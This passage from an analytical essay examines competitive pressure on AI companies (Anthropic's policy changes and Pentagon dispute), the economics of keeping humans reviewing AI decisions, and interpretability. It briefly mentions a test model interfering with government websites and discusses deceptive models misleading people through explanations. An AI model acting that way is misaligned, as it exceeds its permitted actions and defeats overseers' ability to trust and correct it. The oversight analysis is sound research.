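These commitments don't require a delay when Anthropic has close rivals and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy for that situation, which is probably the most likely one. The company revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

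This looks much like the lender's meeting, because a company that understood the danger gave up a restraint its rivals might not share. Competition was only part of the reason, but one executive did cite it, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a forecast of how its rivals would behave. Such a forecast can be wrong, and a company that acts on it may help make it come true.

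Uncertainty about the size of the risk also mattered. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its capability thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but few were persuaded when it was unclear whether a threshold had been crossed. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also failed to act together when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was. Better measurement might therefore have made collective action easier, though Anthropic's explanation is mainly about incentives.

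Some of the old requirements may also have been too hard for any single company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes its highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company without rivals would face the same obstacle, but it could still decide not to build the model, and it would lose less by waiting.

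Others attribute the change to self-interest. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless. If rivals draw the same conclusion, the change could make it harder for companies to reach a later agreement, because each would need to believe the others' promises.

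One way to tell whether competition or self-interest drives a firm is to see what it does when it has no close rivals. Anthropic has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead. If it gains such a lead and continues without a strong argument for safety, competition was not its real reason for continuing. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead, and a company that wants to continue can usually point to a close rival.

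### When one firm's restraint achieves nothing

Anthropic's argument goes further than the ten-firm example. In that example, a firm that keeps review after the other nine have dropped it ends up at −9 instead of −7. Its restraint leaves it 2 worse off but each of the other nine firms 1 better off. The ten firms together avoid 10 of harm and give up a gain of 3.

Anthropic claims that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. For that to be true, the work has to move to someone else. Suppose that when a firm keeps review, impatient customers go to rivals that don't, and a share *s* of the harm it would have caused happens there instead. Its restraint then prevents only 10(1 − *s*) of harm:

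| Share of the harm that moves to rivals | Harm prevented | Gain given up by the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.2 | −2 | 3 |

Restraint makes matters worse only in the last row, where rivals do more harm with the business than the firm would have done by dropping review itself. So a company that uses this argument has to show that its work would move to rivals and that they would handle it less safely. The lender's staff claimed only that the business would move, which is easier to believe. An AI company's claim to be safer than its rivals is harder to check, and several companies can believe it about themselves at once. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic's claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Even if that is right, a pause might move only part of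 the work to rivals, because customers may wait or do without.

### Competition or self-interest

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories range from AI safety researchers to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, even though the company warns that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) lists the Center's more specific charges, including that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

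Anthropic's defence is that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company wants a "race to the top", in which it builds AI carefully, succeeds commercially and makes safety something that companies compete on. Amodei has described how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

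Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this account and finds it believable, though he worries somewhat about false signals. But he points out that a company can lead a race to the top from second place. This is a good objection, because the recruiting story explains why Anthropic needs to be an attractive employer but not why it needs one of the most capable models. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

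A company that races because it fears that someone worse will win behaves much like one that races for money. More information about the danger wouldn't stop either. The motive may not matter much to a regulator who can bind the whole industry, but it matters more when the regulator asks companies for help. A company that would slow down if its rivals did is likely to welcome a rule that binds them all, while one that mainly wants profits is likely to resist the rule or try to shape it to hurt smaller competitors.

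A company's lobbying is therefore better evidence of its motives than its essays about risk. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. The Center for AI Safety accuses it of weakening bills. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation which, by Mowshowitz's account, include outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took Anthropic's September warning seriously, but cautioned against using it as a pretext for entrenching American companies. Both concerns can be right, since a rule can reduce a real danger and still favour the firms that helped write it.

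### The dispute over military use

In early 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department and suffered for it. Its contract with the department barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for operating fully autonomous weapons. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, demanded that the company drop these terms, and threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused. That designation could keep other government contractors from using Anthropic's products.

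Anthropic held to its limits. In a statement quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad*, it said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Hegseth then applied the label, which the government had never used on an American company, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop working with Anthropic. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026), and the label also threatened its business with other contractors. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that Anthropic sued.

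Anthropic's rivals kept selling to the Pentagon. xAI had just agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes. At OpenAI, Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and many employees had signed a letter defending Anthropic. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes how Altman opened his own talks with the Pentagon a day after Hegseth met Amodei, while also urging officials not to apply the label. Hours after Hegseth applied it, he and Altman announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI to take Anthropic's place, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*.

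OpenAI said it had kept the same limits and protected them better by controlling its own safety software, running the models in the cloud, and involving its own security-cleared staff. But Anthropic had wanted an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location and browsing data bought from brokers, and the Pentagon refused. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's contract covers only the "unconstrained" collection of private information. Some critics also feared that the Pentagon could change the provision on autonomous weapons at will.

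Competition explains Altman's choice well, but other explanations are possible. He agreed with his rival's position, defended it and still took the work, and xAI was available if he had refused. OpenAI may also have believed that technical safeguards protect people better than contract terms do, or it may have wanted the contract, which would have been worth having even without a rival. Any of these motives would have led to the same deal, so the deal isn't evidence for one over the others.

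It is also unclear whether competition between states drove Hegseth. The Pentagon held that only US law should limit its use of AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's politics and wanted to destroy its business.

People can also reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic was protecting human control. An elected government was objecting to limits set by a private company, and voters might not want a company to have that power. Understanding AI concludes that only Congress can put meaningful limits on the government's use of AI. Still, the dispute shows that a company's influence depends on how hard it is to replace. Within hours of Anthropic's refusal, the government found another supplier, whose limits may have been weaker.

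### Where restraint held

Before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, the same policy had worked in an easier case. In May 2025, the company turned on stronger protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It reports that it applied them even when it wasn't sure a model had crossed a threshold, and that it could do so without other companies doing the same. Competitors followed its lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's. But the burden of these protections was small enough for Anthropic to keep them, and it abandoned the promise to pause before reaching the levels where it expected the burden to become very large.

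Companies may also hold back on their own after an accident. Amodei wrote in September that less severe incidents like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that discovers its model has been interfering with government websites during tests, for example, could cut off the model's internet access even if no rival did the same, though this would make the tests less realistic.

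The company would have good reason to cut off the access, because officials and journalists would blame it for the interference and it would gain little by leaving the access on. Cutting off the access therefore wouldn't be much evidence that the company would give up a large commercial advantage to protect others.

Amodei's September plan makes a similar division. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The limits on the pace of progress, which would hurt a company's business more if it adopted them alone, depend on coordination among companies and then among governments. He argues that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Coordination is a sensible proposal if competition is the problem, but a company protecting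 its position would also propose it.

The best evidence against the incentive account may be a training delay that Amodei disclosed in November, described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Because the companies are racing each other, a delay can set a company back in a way that admitting evaluators does not. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the delay lasted and what Anthropic would have risked by continuing. If continuing would have produced a model too unreliable to sell, Anthropic had a selfish reason to wait.

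### How society might push back

Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people outside companies and government would react. He blames this on technological determinism, the view that technology mainly drives social change and people mostly respond to it. He makes the same complaint about a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses.

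He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Countries can decide differently, so AI might spread quickly under one government and slowly under another. Forecasts that extend present trends tend to miss changes that result from such decisions.

Some people did act in 2026, which partly supports him. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety. Nolan reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. After OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon, some users uninstalled ChatGPT and downloads of Claude rose. Accelerationists and safety researchers signed the same statement against Anthropic.

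It is harder to show that the opposition changed any decisions. Anthropic's share sale went ahead, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. The employees' statement in July may have helped to persuade Amodei, who used its title for his own proposal, but he attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the attack by AI agents. Jedlička also expects people to organise against the critics (countermobilisation). Governments can also oppose restraint. When Anthropic tried to keep its limits, Hegseth hired another company.

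Opposition may also form more easily against a dangerous new model than against the gradual loss of human control. The protesters in San Francisco had a company to blame, a date to meet and a practice they wanted banned. Loan officers would find it harder to organise if their employers dropped human review one by one, since each lender could point out that its rivals had already done so.

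## What it costs to keep a person in the decision

A lender that keeps its loan officers has to pay their wages. It also loses some applicants to faster rivals, because review takes time. When demand rises, it has to turn business away, because it can't train new officers as quickly as it can run more copies of a model. The officers also change some of the model's decisions, which can make the results better or worse. Wages, delay, lost scale and any lost accuracy add up to the oversight cost, which largely determines *g*, the gain from dropping review.

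### An illustrative estimate

In the ten-firm example, each firm gained £3 million a year by dropping review. The invented figures below show how one lender could gain that much. It receives 100,000 applications a year and has 40 officers, each with 1,500 hours for reviewing, so an officer can spend 36 minutes on each application.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 40 officers at £45,000 each, including taxes and pensions | £1.8 million |
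| Delay | 1,000 good customers leave for a faster lender, each worth £600 in profit | £0.6 million |
| Lost scale | The officers have no time for another 1,000 good customers, each worth £600 | £0.6 million |
| Lost accuracy | The officers overrule the model 4,000 times; half of these changes save £500 each and half cost £500 each | £0 |
| Total | | £3.0 million |

Only the officers' accuracy can count in favour of review. If they were right in 3,000 of their 4,000 changes, they would save the lender a net £1 million, and *g* would fall from 3 to 2. If they were right every time, *g* would fall to 1. The lender's own share of the harm from dropping review, *d*, is also 1, so the lender would then only break even by keeping them. The result depends heavily on what a mistake costs. If each change saved or cost £1,000 instead of £500, officers who were right three times out of four would be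 enough to bring *g* down to 1.

The table covers only the lender's own profits. It leaves out the damage that all ten firms suffer when their models make the same mistake, which the example counts separately as harm.

A real lender could get wages from its payroll and minutes per file from its software logs. To measure the cost of delay, it could vary how long a random sample of applicants waits and count how many leave. Accuracy is harder to measure because, although the lender can test the officers, the model and both together on old applications, it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

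AI can cost much less than a person. An officer in the example costs £18 per file. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that their system for managing rare diseases took 11 minutes per case and about $0.46 in fees for outside models, not counting the cost of the part that runs on local hardware. But giving people AI doesn't always save time. In a trial of 92 physicians described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, help from GPT-4 raised scores on questions about managing patients by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

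### Whether people make the decision more accurate

A lender considering whether to dismiss its loan officers needs to know whether they and the model together do better than the model alone. Most experiments instead test whether people do better with AI than without it, and they usually do. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), people scored 39.1% on a set of office tasks by themselves and 59.6% with an AI assistant. That is a good reason to give people the assistant, but it doesn't show whether people with the assistant do better than the assistant alone.

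*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human–AI pairs with whichever partner did better alone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, the pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. They did worse by 0.27 when the task was to choose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan, and better by 0.19 when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

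The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it don't.

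The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35. The second figure is much less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The experiments also varied widely, so their average is weak evidence about lending.

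Some recent trials compared all three arrangements. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians diagnosed test cases, and those with AI help gave their own opinion either before or after seeing the AI's. Chen and colleagues asked 23 physicians to take patients through every stage of care and counted a rare case as a success only if every stage was right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt collectors had met the legal requirements to win a case that the debtor hadn't contested.

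| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75% | 85% (AI first) or 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| Rare diseases, all stages (Chen and colleagues) | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Debt cases, average of seven requirements (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 94% | 93% |

In the first and last rows, the gap between the pairs and the AI alone is small enough to be due to chance. In the middle row, the physicians lost more than half of what the AI could have achieved. They had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. At the screening stage, they then corrected about half of their wrong answers and changed 7% of their right answers to wrong ones. So they lost accuracy mostly by ignoring good advice rather than following bad advice.

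Newer models have surpassed the ones used in these trials, so AI alone would probably do better today. People working with better AI won't necessarily do better, though. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that AI raised radiologists' average accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

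A person who is worse than the model can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that when forecasters pool their predictions, a weaker one whose errors are unrelated to the others' can improve the result more than a stronger one who repeats their errors. If the ten firms all use similar models, officers who make different mistakes protect the whole sector from making the same bad loans, but each firm gets only a tenth of that benefit.

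Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it is unclear whether the division caused the improvement. Suppose the lender's officers read only the 10,000 files where the model was least sure. If the oversight cost fell in proportion, it would be £0.3 million instead of £3 million. With *d* at 1, the lender would gain from this partial review if it prevented more than 30% of the harm. The review might prevent less than that, because the model could be most confident about the mistakes that all the firms share.

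### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that is better than they are. Between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and computers, known as centaurs, beat the best programs in "freestyle" tournaments. People helped by ruling out sets of moves, so that the computer used its time better, and by comparing the advice of different programs, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big...*, which draws on a post by the economist Tyler Cowen. As of 2008, a team was generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game, but this became less and less true afterward.

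The change is hard to date exactly, partly because the best way to judge a chess move is with another program. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared the two sides statistically using a program called Rybka, but many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased the grades. The author therefore started again with a different program.

Later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players may use any program and think for days. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), the other 120 games produced only one ordinary win. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that in 2017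 he could still beat strong opponents by finding moves that the programs had missed. He thinks programs based on neural networks have nearly ended this.

Those draws show how little a person can now gain for a great deal of work. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one of his games and drew it. The draws don't prove that people add nothing, since two strong programs would probably draw anyway and hide any small human contribution.

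People have also lost the supervisory job they were expected to keep in centaur chess, where humans and programs play as a team. The human player often decided which program to trust when two disagreed, but a program now makes that choice too, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* shares a 2018 prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful human-machine team would last more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. One reader objected that, unlike most human work, chess has limited options and no hidden information. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and the former champion Garry Kasparov shouldn't have drawn general lessons from the success of human-machine teams in chess. Both points seem right. A loan officer can phone the baker and learn about the burst pipe, but a chess player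 has no information about the game that the program lacks. The loan officer's advantage will last as long as she has information that the model lacks, and the lender can shorten that time by giving the model records such as the plumber's invoice.

### When work grows faster than review

AI can increase the work of reviewing by producing more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

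At one company, each active developer submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The company had also gained developers, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
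| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more code than before, but the volume of code grew faster. If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

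Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old review had been unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and the slower problem of code becoming hard to maintain. Code labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from its first human review to approval than other code by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. A manager with only these figures would see thorough review slowing the company down and almost no benefit from it.

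*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Such agents weren't yet in use in early 2024, so AI can't explain all of the difference between this group and other contributors.

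*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI received no comment or review from anyone else. Projects also approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents do much of the reviewing of AI-generated code, and that people often take part by steering an agent. Counting every comment as human oversight therefore overstates how much oversight there is.

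### How oversight becomes nominal

The lender in the example can cut most of its costs and still have a person formally approve every loan. If it allows two minutes per file instead of 36, it needs just over two officers instead of 40, and its wage bill falls from £1.8 million to £0.1 million. Applicants also hear back sooner.

A law that requires only that a person be involved can encourage rubber-stamping. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by adding someone to click "approve". Others require that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, or that oversight be "meaningful", but none of them defines that term.

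Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Training people and telling them to check the machine's output doesn't get rid of automation bias. London police using a live facial recognition system judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. When people overrule an algorithm, they often make things worse. In several parts of the US, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants and detained more people as a result.

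Quotas can make this worse in either direction. The officer with 240 files a day has little time to refuse any. Some of the guidance Green surveyed creates the opposite pressure by treating a decision as automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. An officer could satisfy that rule by turning down a few good applicants every week.

The officer also takes the blame when a loan goes wrong. Managers choose the model and the quota, but her name is on the loan. Green thinks oversight policies shift responsibility in this way from an agency's leaders to front-line staff with little power. For the lender, £0.1 million a year is a low price for having someone to hold responsible.

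Newer evidence partly supports this pessimism. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI. But they resisted wrong advice from the AI only 35% of the time when it included a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Citations also made them more likely to accept good advice, so the lower resistance to wrong advice doesn't show whether explanations improve a reviewer's judgement overall.

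The law students in the study by Worledge and colleagues did better, catching most of the AI's mistakes and working about 26% faster than students without it. They had up to ten minutes per case, a checklist and 80 minutes of training, so their results suggest that Green's conclusion does not apply to reviewers with enough time and a well-defined task.

Oversight can also be nominal without any AI. At the Los Angeles court that the students' work imitated, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on a case file that averages 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests from debt collectors, the court had rejected none for failing the requirements that Worledge and colleagues checked, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Debtors might lose very little protection if AI replaced that review, because they had so little already.

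### Signs of nominal oversight in the data

A low override rate is much more informative alongside an estimate of how often the model is wrong. The share of the model's mistakes that reviewers caught is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If the lender's model is wrong in 5,000 of 100,000 files and the officers overrule it 100 times, they caught at most 2% of its mistakes, even if every override was right. The lender can estimate the error rate by having experienced officers decide a random sample of files without seeing the model's answer.

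A high override rate doesn't prove control, as the judges show, so the lender would do well to check how often the changes were right. It can do this by mixing some files with known errors into the ordinary work, then counting how many the officers catch and how many sound decisions they wrongly change.

Time per file is a useful warning sign, especially compared with how long the documents take to read. But an experienced officer may need only seconds to approve an obviously good application, so how much her times vary is more informative than their average. If she spends the same forty seconds on a routine renewal as on an application from a bakery that has had two bad years, she probably isn't reading either file.

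## What explanation and interpretability can change

A loan officer with two minutes for each file might catch more mistakes if the model explained its recommendations better. In June 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind proposed agentic interpretability, in which the model itself does the teaching (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*). In a summary posted online, they suggested that it could help reduce bad outcomes like gradual disempowerment.

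One reader didn't see how agentic interpretability would help with gradual disempowerment. The reader argued that people and AI both understand what is going on and the trouble comes from the incentives, so an AI that explained the process better wouldn't stop it. Someone replied that agentic interpretability wasn't a complete answer but would help by narrowing the gap between what AI agents do and what a person can follow or take part in.

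The objection fits the lender at the meeting, whose staff understood the harm and dropped review anyway. But the reply is that if a person can follow the AI with less effort, keeping her in the decision costs less, and that cost is a large part of the incentive to remove her. The dispute therefore depends on how much explanations can reduce the cost of human review, and on whether the cheaper review is any good.

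### How a model would teach its user

Under the proposal, a person has a long conversation with a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. Besides answering questions, the LLM might bring up something the user hasn't asked about, suggest what to look at next, or try another approach when the user seems lost. Over many turns, it forms a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, which Kim and colleagues call a mental model, and uses it to tailor its explanations. Meanwhile, the user forms a better mental model of the AI.

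Suppose an officer asks why the lender's model refused the bakery. An ordinary explanation might list the factors that counted most, with last year's loss at the top. To teach her, the model might instead show her three similar files, ask her to predict its score on a fourth, and correct her if she was wrong. After a few weeks, she might know that the model treats any loss as a sign of falling demand, and that she should therefore phone a business that has had a single bad year.

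The most ambitious part of the proposal is for models to teach people "superhuman" concepts, which no person has yet. Kim and colleagues want the teaching to happen in steps, starting with what the learner can manage with some help. One method they discuss adds a new word to the model's vocabulary for an idea that human words don't quite fit, such as the model's own notion of a good answer, so that people can discuss it with the model. They also imagine a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including its failures, that could point out patterns the developers had overlooked. These examples are hypothetical.

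Kim and colleagues admit several limits to their approach. It needs a cooperative model, because a deceptive one could use the conversation to mislead. It is also incomplete, because important behaviour may never come up in the conversation. Models often can't accurately report why they behave as they do, so a fluent explanation may be wrong. The approach will also be hard to test, because every user brings different knowledge and has a different conversation.

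One co-author added online that interpreting AI that might be deceptive was probably not this approach's strength, and worried that models that understood human psychology better might become better at deceiving people.

### Looking inside the model

In inspective interpretability, researchers look for the parts of the input, the training data or the model's internal machinery that produce a given behaviour, which doesn't rely on the model's cooperation in the same way. They can usually share and argue about what they find, such as a list of influential training examples. Two officers who each talk to a model have only their own conversations to share, though Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a report at the end.

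They think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, and they suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery". Researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of a model while asking it to explain what changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see.

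Interpretability methods have had less practical effect than their supporters hoped. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field rewards new methods more than useful ones. They note that better instructions or further training often work better than interpretability methods for changing how a language model behaves. Most of these methods also require access to the model's internal numbers, which a lender that rents its model from an AI company usually can't get.

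Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. That is a good standard for the lender too. If its staff fully understand an excellent explanation of the model but still drop review as planned, the explanation has failed.

### When an explanation could change the decision

An explanation could lead a firm to keep human review, or to restore it, in several ways:

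- **It could correct a false belief about harm.** This works if the firm has underestimated its own share of the harm, and the true figure is larger than what it gains by dropping review.
- **It could cut the oversight cost.** An officer who can check a recommendation in ten minutes costs less than one who needs half an hour.
- **It could let others check a commitment.** Rivals or a regulator could see whether a lender's officers really change decisions, which helps if the lender has made a commitment that somebody wants to enforce.
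- **It could make blame assignable.** If investigators can trace a bad loan to a fault in one lender's model, a court could make that lender pay, provided the law allows it.

The reader's objection is strongest against the first of these benefits, because a firm with accurate beliefs has nothing to correct. Cheaper review could change a firm's decision even if the firm already knows everything about the harm. So could commitments that others can check and a way to assign blame, but these also need an agreement, a regulator or a court.

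### How much cheaper review would have to become

In the ten-firm example, a lender gains £3 million a year by dropping review and bears £1 million of the resulting harm. It will keep review only if the gain, *g*, falls below £1 million. An explanation that lowers *g* to £1.5 million would not change its decision, because the lender would still be £0.5 million better off dropping review.

The lender's officers spend 36 minutes on each file. If its costs from wages, delay and lost business are proportional to that time, explanations that shorten the review would reduce all three. Explanations might also help the officers choose which of the model's decisions to overrule. If 3,000 of their 4,000 changes were right instead of 2,000, the lender would save £1 million.

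| What the explanations achieve | *g* (£ million) | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | Drops review |
| 3,000 of the 4,000 changes are right | 2.0 | Drops review |
| Each file takes 18 minutes | 1.5 | Drops review |
| Each file takes 9 minutes | 0.75 | Keeps review |
| Each file takes 18 minutes, and 3,000 changes are right | 0.5 | Keeps review |

If explanations only halve the time that review takes, all ten firms still drop it and end up at −7 each, as they would have without the explanations. Officers in a pilot study could work twice as fast and like the new system, and the firms might still dismiss them a month later. Halving the time and improving the officers' judgement are together enough for the firms to keep review, but neither is enough alone.

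A lender that finds review only just worthwhile may soon drop it. With time savings alone, review has to take less than 12 minutes per file for the lender to keep it. At 11 minutes, *g* is about 0.92, and the lender is about £83,000 a year better off keeping its officers. If customers then became impatient enough to double the cost of delay, *g* would rise to 1.1 and the lender would drop review. The same could happen if the model's reasoning became harder to follow and each file took two minutes longer to review.

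Explanations can also help engineers fix the model, which leaves the officers with fewer mistakes to catch. In the last row of the table, the officers make 3,000 good changes and 1,000 bad ones. If engineers fixed half of the mistakes that the good changes correct, the officers would save only £0.25 million instead of £1 million. That would raise *g* from 0.5 to 1.25, so the lender would drop review. Its loans might well be better than before, but it would have no officers to notice if the model got worse again.

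### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

There is some evidence that people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without human instruction. Their method combined looking inside the model with teaching:

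1. They searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that separate the plans AlphaZero chooses from those it rejects.
2. They kept patterns that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
3. They discarded any pattern that another AI couldn't learn from examples.
4. They found positions that illustrated the remaining patterns and turned them into puzzles.

Four grandmasters first tried some of the puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

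| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn move left a weakness that later made a queen sacrifice possible. After seeing this, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained why it worked.

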